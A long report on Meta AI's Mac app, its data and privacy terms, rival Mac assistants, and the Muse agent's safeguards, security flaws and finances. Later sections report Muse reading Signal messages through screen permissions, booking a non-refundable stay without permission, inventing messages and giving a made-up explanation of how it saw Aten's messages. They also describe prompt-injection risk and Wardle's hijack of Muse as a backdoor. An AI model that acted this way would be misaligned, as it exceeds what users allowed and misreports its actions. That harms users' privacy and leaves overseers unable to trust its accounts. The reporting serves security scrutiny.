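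Google requires developers to state, in the app or on their website, that they comply with its limits on data use. Such a statement from Meta could settle the question, but none has turned up for Meta AI's Workspace connector. OpenAI refers to Google-specific limits in the help page for its own Google connector. Meta has made clearer promises for other connections. It says it never trains its models on calendar data and stores only events from the past few months and the next few, although it doesn't mention ads. Meta's *How to connect and use fitness apps with AI glasses* rules out using connected fitness data for training or ad personalisation.

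Google's rules don't protect the whole conversation, even if Meta follows them strictly. Suppose the assistant summarises a supplier's email and the owner replies, "They want 20% more from October, but we can only afford 10%." The owner typed that sentence, so Meta can treat it like any other chat. The summary is harder to classify because Meta counts the assistant's responses as AI interactions, while Google applies its limits to data derived from a user's account. To comply, Meta would have to keep such answers separate from its training and advertising data, and it hasn't said whether it does.

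Google's rules also don't cover a Google Sheet that the owner shares as a window or attaches as a downloaded file, because Meta then gets it from the owner. Sharing one window exposes far less data than connecting a mailbox, but Meta's use of that data is less restricted.

### How the account ties the data to a person

People can use meta.ai in a browser without logging in, but the Mac app requires an account, which gives Meta a profile it can attach the conversations to. Meta says it personalises answers using details such as the user's age, gender, location and interests, which it infers partly from the posts and ads they look at. According to 9to5Mac, data from AI use on one Meta platform also reaches the others if the accounts are connected.

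If a shop owner signs in to the Mac app with the Facebook account she uses to follow friends, her questions about the shop can affect the ads she sees at home. A separate business account, kept out of her Accounts Centre, would help. It might not keep her business and private activity completely separate, because Meta also collects identifiers that link accounts used on the same device.

In *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026), Meta announced that it would use what other businesses tell it about people, such as their purchases, to personalise AI responses as well as ads. The change took effect in the summer of 2026. At launch, Meta excluded the European region, the UK, South Korea, Brazil and six other countries, according to *Meta website activity personalize feeds*.

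People can turn this personalisation off, but Meta also announced the end of a setting that let them disconnect such data from their accounts. eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* (2026) says the two controls aren't equivalent, because Meta hasn't said that turning off personalisation deletes or disconnects the data. The article also says that personalising an answer is different from training a model, and that Meta's announcement doesn't mention training.

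A small firm that uses the assistant's advertising analysis must report its website's purchases to Meta, and that data may shape the AI answers its customers receive. eWeek advises businesses to check whether they have told their customers about such uses.

### Incognito Chat

Meta's strongest privacy protection is Incognito Chat, often called Incognito Mode, which it announced in May 2026. Meta promises in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* that nobody, including Meta, can read these conversations, that it doesn't save them, and that messages disappear by default.

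The feature uses Private Processing, a system that Meta (2025) developed so that AI could do things like summarise WhatsApp messages without giving Meta access to them. The model still runs on a server, but inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. In a typical system of this kind, the user's app asks for a signed certificate that identifies the software in the protected area. If the app recognises the software as an approved version, it encrypts the question so that only the protected area can decrypt it. The model answers there, and the software encrypts the reply before sending it back, so the people who run the server see only encrypted data.

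The certificate shows which software is running, but not whether that software is safe. Independent experts need to be able to examine the software for flaws that could leak a conversation. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that the mechanism meant to help outsiders verify Meta's system has faced scrutiny. The article describes Incognito Chat as better than an ordinary chat for sensitive personal questions, but says it doesn't settle every compliance issue.

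Android Authority noticed that Meta's announcement does not explicitly rule out training on incognito chats. The omission is probably not a loophole, because training on these chats would be hard to reconcile with Meta's promise that it can neither read nor save them.

It's unclear whether the Mac app has incognito chats. In July, Meta wrote that they were "always there" in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai. KNTS mentioned the mode in an article about the Mac app but didn't say that it works there. Mac owners who can't find it in the app can try meta.ai.

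Incognito Chat is also unlikely to work with the functions that make the Mac app useful to a business. MacRumors (2026) reported at launch that it accepted only text, which would rule out the screenshot in window sharing. A Monday report has to be stored between runs, but an incognito chat disappears. Connectors would have to send at least a request for data to Google or Meta's advertising systems. Incognito Chat can search the web without linking the search to the user, but a request for a shop's own ad results has to identify the shop. Meta hasn't documented whether connectors work in this mode, so owners can't be sure that Incognito Chat protects their company files.

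### Meta's replies to its critics

Meta defended the June change by saying that it wasn't collecting new data and that people remained in control of how it used their data. It also argues that personalised ads help people discover things they like, such as a local ice cream shop, and keep its services free. The argument about new data is fair for purchase records Meta already had, but it doesn't apply to the Mac app, because a supplier's contract in a shared window may well be new to Meta.

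Meta also says in its privacy policy that it doesn't sell people's information and never will. But it can still earn money from a conversation by using it to choose an ad, without sharing any of the conversation with the advertiser.

Incognito Chat is a better answer, at least for personal questions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said people need ways to discuss sensitive topics without anyone else having access. But as eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* notes, it is hard for anyone to scrutinise how the AI handles questions that even Meta can't see. WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, told reporters that the AI has safeguards and refuses questions that seem harmful or illegal.

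Meta doesn't appear to have replied directly to Axios's reading of its policy. Thurrott (2026) doubted that users would trust the app to control their computers, if it ever gained that ability, given how Meta already uses their data. Zuckerberg has written that he wants personal agents to have protection similar to Incognito Chat's, but Axios noted in August that Meta had given no details. Meta has since made a different promise about advertising for its separate Muse agent, but that promise doesn't apply to the Mac app.

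## How it compares with other assistants on the Mac

When Meta released its Mac app on 19 August 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini already had Mac apps. Apple was still testing Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant, and had scheduled its release with macOS 27 for 14 September, according to 9to5Mac's *macOS 27 Golden Gate*.

There are two ChatGPT apps for the Mac, and the table covers the newer one. On 9 July, OpenAI turned its Codex app into a new ChatGPT app and renamed the older ChatGPT app ChatGPT Classic, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026). All dates are in 2026 and show when the maker released a feature or when the maker or a reviewer described it. Entries marked "n.d." come from undated help pages.

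| | Meta AI | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Siri AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Apple's toolkits, web content in chats (Aug) | Grew out of the Codex app (July) | Electron (June) | Native, with converted Android code (Apr) | Part of macOS 27 (Sept) |
| Reading a window | Visible text and screenshot (Aug) | Available text and screenshot, in Codex (Aug) | Whole window or selected area (n.d.) | Whole window (Apr) | Selected window (Sept) |
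| Dictation into other programs | Yes (Aug) | Not in OpenAI's launch post (July) | No, only into Claude (n.d.) | Yes, English first (July) | Yes, through macOS (Sept) |
| Local files | Attached files (Aug) | Yes, with permission (July) | Yes, in Cowork and Claude Code (n.d.) | Files and folders the user chooses (Aug) | Questions about a selected file (June) |
| Computer control | No (Aug) | Yes (Apr) | Yes, on paid plans (Mar) | File tasks only, on the Ultra plan (Aug) | Actions within supported apps (Sept) |
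| Connectors | Facebook, Instagram, Meta ads, Google Workspace (Aug) | Meta ads (Apr), Gmail, Slack and others (July), iCloud Mail (Oct) | Slack, calendars and others (Mar), Meta ads (Apr) | Google Drive, Photos, NotebookLM (Apr) | Apple's apps and others that support Spotlight (June) |
| Price | Free, more use with Meta One (Aug) | Free, more use on paid plans (July) | Free chat, Cowork on paid plans (n.d.) | Free, or $7.99 to $249.99 a month (Apr) | Included, limits may apply (Sept) |
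| Account | Meta (Aug) | ChatGPT (July) | Claude (n.d.) | Google (Aug) | iCloud, to sync chats (June) |

By December, rival assistants had added more features than Meta. Siri AI was available as a beta, and MacRumors reported on 27 October that ChatGPT could use iCloud Mail and Calendar. Meta doesn't appear to have added computer control to its Mac app, and offers it through the separate Muse agent.

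### Window sharing and dictation

Gemini already had window sharing before August. In April, Google (2026) suggested that users share a window with a complex chart and ask for the three biggest takeaways. Meta's feature is much the same. Claude users can double-tap the Option key, then click on a window or drag across part of the screen to share it, according to Anthropic's *Use quick entry with Claude Desktop on Mac*. This also works on the free plan.

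For some documents, ChatGPT Classic handles attachments better than Meta's app. In Daring Fireball's *Allen Pike, Back in November*, Gruber praised its ability to attach a chat to an open document in Notes or the text editor BBEdit. The attachment is live, so if a café owner corrects a price in an attached note, ChatGPT gets the new price. A user of Meta's app would probably have to attach the window again. Gruber wrote this three days before OpenAI replaced the app. OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* says Classic will get further model updates and bug fixes, but doesn't mention live attachments in the new app.

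Google also released dictation three weeks before Meta did. In *Gemini for macOS adds new natural language capabilities*, Friedman and Zhou (2026) explain that the user holds the Fn key and speaks into any window, and Gemini removes the "ums" and follows corrections made mid-sentence. Users who turn on an extra setting can also highlight a stiff reply to a customer and tell Gemini to make it friendlier. The reports on Meta's dictation describe only transcription.

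Meta's dictation is the better choice for people who don't write in English, because Google's started with English only. It also works on older Macs than Apple's newest dictation, which handles punctuation and formatting automatically but requires an M3 chip or later and at least 12 GB of memory (Apple, 2026). An M1 MacBook Air can run Meta's app and most of Siri AI, but not Apple's newest dictation.

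Meta AI and Gemini use the same shortcuts, Option-Space for a question and Fn for dictation. Users who install both apps can change all of Gemini's shortcuts.

### Operating other programs

Thurrott pointed out at launch that ChatGPT and Claude could already take control of a computer, and their makers' pages confirm this. OpenAI introduced this on the Mac in April, though not at first in the EU or the UK, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Codex Update Adds Computer Use, Image Generation, and Memory on Mac* (2026). By July, ChatGPT could click, type and move files in the background and on a schedule. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says the desktop app includes Work mode on every plan, even the free one, although long tasks use more of a plan's allowance.

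Claude has been able to control a computer since March, as a preview in Claude Code and in Cowork, its mode for longer office tasks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026), it first tries connected services such as Slack or a calendar, and uses the screen only as a last resort. This is sensible because a connector returns exact data, while a click can land on the wrong button.

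Gemini and Siri AI are more limited. Gemini Spark, an agent included in Google's most expensive plan, can rename and organise files, but only in folders the user has connected. Siri AI can draft an email or add an event to a calendar through actions that apps provide.

If a shop owner has 300 badly named product photos, Meta's app can suggest a naming system, while ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini Spark can rename the files. This difference matters much less to an owner who only wants advice about an advertisement.

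### Whether only Meta can read Meta's data

On 29 April, Meta opened a beta that let Claude and ChatGPT connect to its advertising accounts. The assistants could edit campaigns as well as read reports, whereas similar services from Google and Amazon had started out mainly read-only, according to PPC Land (2026). Meta later promised small businesses answers "drawn from the context only Meta has", such as the performance of their ads, in a passage Engadget quoted, but for ads this was already untrue because of the beta.

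Jon Loomer Digital's *Meta Ads AI Connectors and Claude* describes how to connect Claude to a Meta ad account. The user adds Meta's server address to Claude as a custom connector, logs in through Facebook and chooses which business accounts to share. A free Claude account is enough, though it allows only one custom connector at a time. At the time, Claude had 29 tools for the ad account, including one that finds unusual changes in performance and another that compares an ad set with aggregated results from similar advertisers. Meta AI's comparisons with other brands use only public information, so Claude may get better data for these comparisons.

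Meta AI appears only to advise on campaigns, while Claude can also create them, though they stay paused until the owner activates them. A firm that advertises on several platforms has another reason to prefer Claude or ChatGPT, since either could in principle combine Meta's results with those from Google and Amazon.

Jon Loomer Digital warns that these connections give Claude access to everything the person's Facebook login can reach, which for an agency may include its clients' ad accounts. Some advertisers reported that Meta had shut down their accounts after they connected AI tools without its approval. Digiday found no confirmed link between the connections and the shutdowns, and Meta's official connectors should be safer. Meta advises against letting an agent make changes if it also processes untrusted content, because of the risk of prompt injection.

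Meta's claim is stronger for unpaid posts. Its other official server for AI agents, described in Lieberman's *Announcing Meta Social Technologies MCP* (2026), helps developers fix their software and doesn't report how many people saw a post. Outside apps can still retrieve such figures for professional accounts, according to Meta's *Instagram Platform overview*, and other developers have built connectors that use this access. Improvado's *Instagram MCP* advertises one that lets users ask Claude or ChatGPT about unpaid posts. A free, open-source alternative listed on Glama runs on the user's own computer, but the user has to obtain and store the login credentials.

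Meta AI's advantage is convenience. A baker, for example, can connect an Instagram account in the assistant without installing anything or trusting another company with the data. On their pages for Gemini and Siri AI, Google and Apple don't describe any connection to Meta's statistics.

### What reviewers think of the apps

Most articles about Meta's app describe its features, and few of the writers report using it for long. Gruber's approval rests only on the Settings window and a remark that Meta seems keener on native apps for the Mac than for Windows. Most of his description comes from Hall. Gruber had warned in July that a native Mac app isn't necessarily a good one.

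Gruber's example was Gemini. In Daring Fireball's *Google’s Gemini Mac App Is Native, in a Distinctly Google Way* (2026), he complained that the app installs two background helpers without asking, one that opens when the user logs in and one that updates Google's software. If the user removes them, Gemini silently puts them back, and it has no setting to prevent this. Gruber deleted the app, objecting that Google treats other people's computers as its own. *Gemini App for Mac* (2026), on Michael Tsai's blog, reports that other users had the same experience and that one of them deleted the app after half an hour.

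The same page shows how loosely the word "native" can be used. A Google executive called Gemini "100% native Swift", but the developer Gus Mueller found 1,856 components in it with names beginning with "Java", apparently converted from Android code. Hall complained that one of his conversations wouldn't continue in the app, which showed a button to open the website instead.

Gruber likes Claude's app even less. In June and July he still preferred ChatGPT, now called ChatGPT Classic, but described it as only the closest to good of the group. He said in July that he stays with it because it looks and feels like a Mac app and can attach chats to open documents, not because it uses Apple's toolkits. In April, MacStories doubted that a single OpenAI app could hold so many functions without putting off some users. OpenAI has since added ordinary chat to that app.

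Thurrott doubted that people would trust Meta enough to let it control their computers, and reactions to the Muse agent a month later gave mixed evidence on this. The columnist M.G. Siegler, quoted by Tsai, said his readers' most common response was that they would never trust Meta with their data. Yet Muse was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States for days. People who write to a technology columnist probably care more about privacy than most, and downloading an app is a much smaller step than letting it operate a Mac.

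Apple has the strongest answer to doubts about privacy. It says that when Siri AI uses a server, nobody at Apple can see the user's data, the server doesn't store it, and outside experts can verify this. Meta makes a similar promise only for Incognito Chat.

### How good the answers are

How well a Mac app is made doesn't determine how good its answers are. The reviewer for TechRadar's *I tried Meta's new Muse Spark AI model* found the model's pictures polished and the text in them correctly spelled. When asked to run a timer in the background, the model replied that it couldn't and wrote a small timer program instead. The reviewer for BGR's *5 Siri AI Features That Will Change How You Use Your iPhone* kept expecting Siri AI to make mistakes and was surprised by its accuracy, including when it explained how to find something on a Mac. Both reviews are impressions based on a handful of requests.

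Independent scores are more systematic. Artificial Analysis gave the first Muse Spark 39.9% on Humanity's Last Exam in Thinking mode, *Life After Llama* reports:

| Model, spring 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.6% |
| Muse Spark, Thinking mode | 39.9% |

The exam has about 2,500 questions, so the 1.7-point gap between Muse Spark and GPT-5.4 could well be chance, but Gemini's lead of almost five points over Muse Spark probably isn't. Meta's own figure of 58% is for the slower Contemplating mode, so it isn't comparable with these scores.

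These scores are too old to rank the apps now. Meta had reached Muse Spark 1.3 by September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 in October, according to MacRumors. PointerBench is newer and closer to office work, but its main results don't include Meta's models.

Users may not get the model with the best score. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, subscribers to Plus and higher plans got the version called Sol, while people on the free and Go plans got Terra. A free user who chose ChatGPT because of Sol's results would have been using Terra.

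Even a current score on such an exam would be little help in judging an office assistant, because the exam gives every model the complete question, while at work what the model receives depends on the app. A weaker model that gets all 200 orders in a file may total them correctly, while a stronger one that gets only 40 will report the wrong total. The exam also doesn't test whether an assistant notices that a refund is missing, or whether it leaves a budget unchanged when the owner has only asked for advice.

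A small firm can compare two assistants fairly by giving both the same order sheet from last month and asking for a total it already knows. It can then repeat the question with a shared window to see which app handles the missing rows better.

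## Muse on the Mac, from reading the screen to acting on the computer

A mistake by an assistant that can only read leaves its user with a wrong answer, but an agent that acts can also delete a file or send an email by mistake, and the user may not find out until afterwards. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, wrote on X that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email.

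Prompt injection also does more harm when the software can act. In a post on agent security, Meta lists the theft of private data, actions forced on the user's behalf and disruption of systems among the possible results. Its remedy, the "Agents Rule of Two", concerns three properties of an agent:

- It processes material that a stranger could have written.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
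- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session, unless a person supervises it. When a shop owner shares a customer's email with the Meta AI Mac app, the app has the first two and, apart from web searches, lacks the third. An agent that also answers the email has all three, so it needs supervision.

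### Manus Desktop

Meta owned an agent that could act on a Mac five months before it released the Meta AI app. It bought the AI company Manus in December 2025, and Manus released Manus Desktop in March 2026. The Manus agent had previously worked only in the cloud. The My Computer feature let it work on the user's own files, as Hall reported in *Meta’s Manus launches ‘My Computer’*.

The program runs commands in Terminal, the macOS app for controlling the computer with typed instructions. These commands let the agent read and edit files and open other programs without having to find the right button on the screen. In one of Manus's examples, a florist has thousands of photos in a single folder. The agent looks at each photo, creates folders for categories such as bouquets and potted plants, and moves every photo into one of them. In another example, an accountant needs to rename hundreds of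 invoices.

A single command can change every file in a folder, which makes commands fast but also riskier than clicks. Manus had users approve the agent's actions, but someone who has never used Terminal can't easily tell a command that moves photos from one that overwrites them.

It isn't clear what has happened to Manus Desktop since then. Meta's announcement of the Muse agent six months later doesn't mention Manus, so it is also unclear whether Muse uses any of Manus's technology.

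### What the Muse agent can do

Meta announced Muse on 8 September 2026 and released it in the United States for iPhones, Android phones and the web. People give it jobs by messaging it in its own app or in WhatsApp. It is free for light use, with subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month.

According to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*, Muse can handle more complicated tasks than the Meta AI assistant and work on them on its own. It can open a browser, fill out forms and pay for things, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It also makes unprompted suggestions. If an online service offers an API, Muse can write its own connection to it. Vishal Shah, who runs Meta's AI products, told Engadget that "it isn't really limited in what it can do".

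In a VentureBeat test described in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, Columbus (2026) connected Muse to a Google Sheet and asked it to add news of a business deal. Nine seconds later, the sheet had a new row with the time, headline, source and web address. By contrast, reports on the Meta AI app describe it making new spreadsheets, but not editing a firm's existing ones.

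The Mac version arrived on 17 September, according to an update to Hall (2026), *Meta AI launches Muse personal agent, including apps for iPhone and Mac*. With the user's permission, it can use the Mac's own programs to work with files, messages, calendar entries, notes and mail, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Tsai. It keeps running when the user closes its window. The owner of the pottery shop could ask it to find last year's price list on her Mac, check her calendar for the next craft fair and write to the organiser in Mail. The Meta AI app could help her word the email, but she would have to do the other steps herself.

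### How the safeguards work in the cloud

Suppose the owner asks Muse to read an email from her clay supplier and reply with an order for 50 kilograms. She has connected her email account to Muse, so Muse can do the whole task in Meta's cloud.

Each person's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. The machine has its own browser, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* says no one else's agent can reach it. The machine also holds the passwords and access tokens for connected services, but in a separate store that the agent can't read. Muse therefore couldn't reveal the owner's email password even if a hidden line in the supplier's email instructed it to.

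A second agent, Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same machine and must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. SiliconANGLE explains that Sentinel checks whether an existing policy authorises each outgoing action. It can then allow the action, block it or ask the user. The user can grant read and write access separately, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. If she has allowed Muse to read her mail but not send any, it can fetch the supplier's message but not answer it. When Sentinel approves a request, it adds the real credential as the request leaves.

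Sentinel can confirm that Muse is allowed to write to the supplier, but not necessarily that 50 kilograms is the right amount. If Muse has misread the email, it could place the wrong order without violating any of its permissions.

Muse is supposed to check with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Less risky tasks can go ahead if the user has authorised them before. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving them without thinking. That worry is sensible, but this approach leaves Meta to decide which actions are sensitive, and the check can evidently fail. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports a Meta employee's account that Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Meta's terms hold the user responsible for what the agent does.

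Muse keeps an audit trail that shows the user everything it has done and plans to do. The user can catch a planned order in time but can't recall an email that Muse has already sent. The trail is for the individual user, and Columbus found no equivalent for a company's security staff, who may not know that an employee has connected Muse to the firm's systems. If the employee gives Muse an API key, a password-like code for software, tools that only monitor OAuth connections won't detect this access.

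Meta promises that Muse doesn't share conversations, or data in the virtual machine, with the company's ad systems. This is a much stronger commitment than Meta makes for Meta AI, whose chats can influence ads in most countries. Purchases are a partial exception, since Meta told Engadget that they could "indirectly" affect the ads people see. For example, if the owner orders clay from a website that reports its sales to Meta, Meta could presumably learn of the order from the website.

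Meta could also change its mind. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* calls the promise "a policy rather than a property of the system", because Meta still has technical access to the data. Meta planned to end that access later in 2026 with a Confidential VM, which encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds. No report of its release has turned up. Meta may also train its models on what people tell Muse unless they opt out.

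### Which safeguards still help on the Mac

Meta described this system nine days before it released the Mac version, when Muse could reach a person's data only through the cloud or a phone. The files on a Mac are outside the virtual machine. To reach them, Muse needs a program on the Mac itself, and that program isn't in a sandbox, according to the Mac developer Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*. How much protection remains depends on the safeguard:

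| Safeguard | Protection when Muse works on the Mac |
|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Still separates one user's agent from another's, but doesn't contain the Mac's files or programs |
| Stored credentials | Still hidden from the agent for connected services, but not if the user keeps passwords in an ordinary file |
| Sentinel | Unclear for actions that Muse takes inside Mac programs |
| Approval | Should still apply to emails and purchases |
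| Audit trail | Useful afterwards, if it includes what Muse did on the Mac |
| Advertising promise | Should cover Mac data once it is in a conversation or the virtual machine |

The most important uncertainty is whether Sentinel can stop actions Muse takes through apps on the Mac. When Muse sends an email through a connected Gmail account, Sentinel can stop the request as it leaves the virtual machine. But if Muse uses Apple's Mail app, the app sends the message over the Mac's own internet connection. Sentinel may check the instruction on its way from the cloud to the Mac, but Meta's launch announcement doesn't cover this case.

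Tests that Reuters organised in November showed that Muse's list of connected apps does not reliably limit what it can read on a Mac. For *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, Paul (2026) worked with staff of the messaging service Signal and of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on an Apple laptop. Instead of using Meta's connector tool, Muse used the Mac's accessibility and screenshot functions, which it had received permission to use during setup, and returned the text of the messages. Signal encrypts messages in transit but has to show them to their owner in readable form, which is how Muse could read them.

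Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told Reuters that Muse has to see and interact with people's computers to work for them, and can access other apps only through permissions they explicitly grant. The Accessibility permission covers Signal as well as whichever program the user had in mind, so a user can explicitly grant it and still be surprised by what Muse can access.

The most dependable safeguard on the Mac is therefore Apple's permission system. Users who don't want Muse to read other programs can turn off its Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions in System Settings, although Muse will then be able to do much less. The same requests failed on an iPhone, where Apple gives apps far less access to each other.

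### Jason Aten's messages

Jason Aten, a contributing editor at *Inc.* magazine, had complained about something similar in September. He posted screenshots of Muse asking him about a conversation he was having in Messages, Apple's chat program. Aten said he had never given Muse access to his messages. When he asked how it knew about them, Muse answered, "I saw the notification previews, not your message history." According to the Verge article that Tsai quotes, Muse had no good explanation of how it had received the previews.

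Meta disputed his account. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, said the company didn't believe Muse had read the messages without Aten's consent.

Reece then tested whether this was technically possible. He added code to his own Mac program, which also runs without a sandbox, to open the database where Messages stores its conversations. macOS blocked it because the program didn't have Full Disk Access, which users have to grant themselves. He also tried to have the program open the database through Terminal, but macOS displayed a confirmation request that Aten would have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse almost certainly doesn't read the database without permission, and that its explanation about notifications was made up.

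His test is good evidence about the database, but Muse may not have needed the database. The Signal tests later showed that the agent can read what another program displays, so an open Messages window would have been enough. A preview that appeared briefly in the corner of the screen may also have been enough, in which case Muse's explanation was closer to the truth than Reece thought. If Aten had turned on the two permissions during setup, Meta could honestly say that he had consented, even though he could honestly say that he had never given Muse his messages. This seems the most likely explanation, but it is unproven because no record of the permissions on Aten's Mac has turned up.

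The agent's own account can't settle the matter, because a language model asked about its earlier behaviour will usually give a plausible answer whether or not it has any record of what happened.

Paul also reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour by Muse. One employee, who used it to check weather and tides for fishing, suddenly received balances for two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared the figures belonged to somebody else. Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents" and said many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, in which the model invented information, and that Meta had already addressed them.

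Constantin reports that a member of Meta's Superintelligence team had given colleagues a more specific explanation. Muse has built-in prompts that push it to engage people between sessions, and it appeared to invent messages in response. Reuters couldn't establish whether the sensitive details were real or invented. Invented details would be much better for privacy than leaked ones, but inventing messages is still a serious fault in an agent that acts, because Muse could move an appointment or cancel an order based on a message nobody sent.

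Aten's complaint had one practical result. According to Paul, Apple changed its operating system in the week of 18 November to give people more control over how agents use their data.

### Patrick Wardle's flaw

On 21 September, four days after the Mac version came out, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a zero-day in it, a flaw that becomes known before the software's maker has a fix. Wardle founded the Objective-See Foundation, which specialises in Mac security, and used to work for NASA and the National Security Agency.

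Muse's Mac program sends dictated speech to a server for transcription. An undocumented setting controlled which server it used, and any software running under the user's account could change that setting without special permission from macOS. An attacker could therefore redirect the speech to a server they controlled and receive both the user's spoken requests and the authentication token, the code that proves to Meta's servers that a command comes from the account's owner.

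With the token, the attacker could control the victim's Muse. In his demonstration, Wardle used a hijacked session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona and make it start scanning for nearby Bluetooth devices. He said it was trivial to turn Muse into "the ultimate backdoor".

Meta fixed the program within a day by removing the setting from the public version, and Wardle confirmed that the fix worked. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs stressed that the flaw was a local privilege escalation, not a remote exploit. To use it, an attacker first had to get software running on the Mac.

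Singleton's description is accurate but understates the flaw. Wardle pointed out that an attacker could meet this condition by tricking someone into pasting a command into their Mac, a common scam. Malware installed this way would normally still trigger Apple's permission requests before it could read the user's messages or track a phone. By taking over Muse, it could use the access the user had already granted to Meta.

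Before the disclosure, Meta had spent two weeks promoting Muse's security, partly by offering rewards of up to $300,000 to people who reported flaws, according to Waichulis (2026) in *Security Bite*. Columbus notes that Wardle didn't defeat the protections in the cloud. Those protections control what the agent does without its owner's consent, so they are presumably much less useful against someone who can give it orders as the owner.

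There are no known reports of criminals using the flaw before it was fixed. Wardle's finding concerns only the Muse program, and there is no evidence that the Meta AI app, which has its own dictation, had the same flaw.

### The Meta AI app since September

Meta has said little about its first Mac app since releasing Muse. The last update reported was the new speech model for dictation on 1 September, which Hall covered. On 6 September, the download link on Meta's website still read "Download for Mac (Beta)", according to Gruber. No later evidence has turned up, so the app is probably still in beta, though Meta could have dropped the label without anyone reporting it.

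The app doesn't appear to have gained computer control either. Meta put that ability into Muse instead.

Meta hasn't announced that Muse will replace the app, and there are reasons to keep both. Muse launched only in the United States, while people in several other countries could already install the Meta AI app. Also, someone who only wants to ask about a spreadsheet doesn't need an agent that can read their messages and send email.

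Still, Meta is putting much more effort into promoting Muse. It advertised the agent in the New York subway in October and has promoted it heavily on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. By mid-November, people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times, and Meta said about a quarter of account holders returned each day. Meta doesn't seem to have published figures for the Meta AI app on the Mac. If Muse keeps growing, Meta may eventually see little point in maintaining two Mac apps that take questions, accept dictation and run on the same family of models.

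There is still no sign of a Windows version of the Meta AI app, although Thurrott reported in August that Meta was working on one. Microsoft announced on 7 October that Muse would get its own Windows app, but neither company gave a release date, according to Blake (2026) in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Coming to Windows PCs*. It is unclear from the announcement whether Meta has dropped the earlier plan.

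## Why Meta is building tools for businesses and creators

Meta makes almost all its money from advertising. In the third quarter of 2026, ads brought in $63.06 billion, or 97.6%, of its $64.60 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). The other $1.54 billion came from everything else Meta sells, including headsets, smart glasses and subscriptions.

Meta doesn't appear to disclose how much of its advertising revenue comes from small firms. Counting small advertisers wouldn't be enough to work out their share, because one carmaker can spend more than hundreds of bakeries combined.

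Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier, and the average price per ad rose 14%. Together, these increases imply ad revenue growth of about 25% (1.10 × 1.14), close to the 26% that EconoTimes reports. Price probably matters more than the number of ads in the long run, because people will only tolerate so many ads between their friends' posts.

Advertisers set that price by bidding against each other in Meta's auction. A shop that earns more from each ad can afford to bid more, so Meta benefits from any tool that makes a small firm's ads work better. But if six bakeries in one town all get better ads, they can all bid more for the same local customers, and part of the gain may go to Meta instead of the bakeries.

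### How a free assistant could pay

Meta's costs are growing much faster than its revenue. Meta (2026) reported that costs rose 68% in the third quarter, to $51.6 billion, while operating income fell 37%, to $13 billion. In *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, Gerut (2026) explains that legal settlements account for some of this. But Meta also spent $34.91 billion on capital projects such as data centres, nearly twice as much as a year earlier. Its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was negative.

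The most obvious way for a free assistant to earn money is through more advertising. If the pottery shop spends $1,000 a month on ads and the owner spends 5% more because of advice from Meta AI, Meta receives another $50 a month, over three times the price of its cheapest subscription for businesses. Across Meta, 1% more advertising would have added about $630 million in the third quarter.

Matching that with subscriptions at $14.99 a month would take about 14 million customers. Reuters' *Meta launches subscriptions with enhanced AI features* (2026) gives a total of 15 million for Meta One before its full launch in September, but this includes trials, and many paying customers may have chosen cheaper plans. If all 15 million paid $3.99 a month, Meta would collect about $180 million a quarter, less than 0.3% of its revenue, before the app stores took their share.

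Meta may still want the subscriptions for other reasons. The Decoder's *Meta One* describes them as a way for Meta to depend less on advertising, and probably also to justify its AI spending to investors. Subscriptions also bring in money from heavy users, who cost the most to serve.

Agents that answer customers could earn Meta money from both fees and ads. Meta sells ads that open a chat with the business. If someone taps a bakery's ad at 11 p.m. and asks whether the birthday cakes contain nuts, an agent can reply before the person tries another bakery. The bakery may then pay for more automatic replies, and it also has a reason to buy more of those ads.

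### Meta One's prices and limits

Meta had been testing Meta One for months before it added AI packages in late August, a week after the Mac app came out. *Meta adds new AI subscription packages* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the packages as an attempt to earn money from Meta's AI investments. Meta One launched in full on 15 September at $2.99 to $499 a month, according to *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'* (Bell, 2026).

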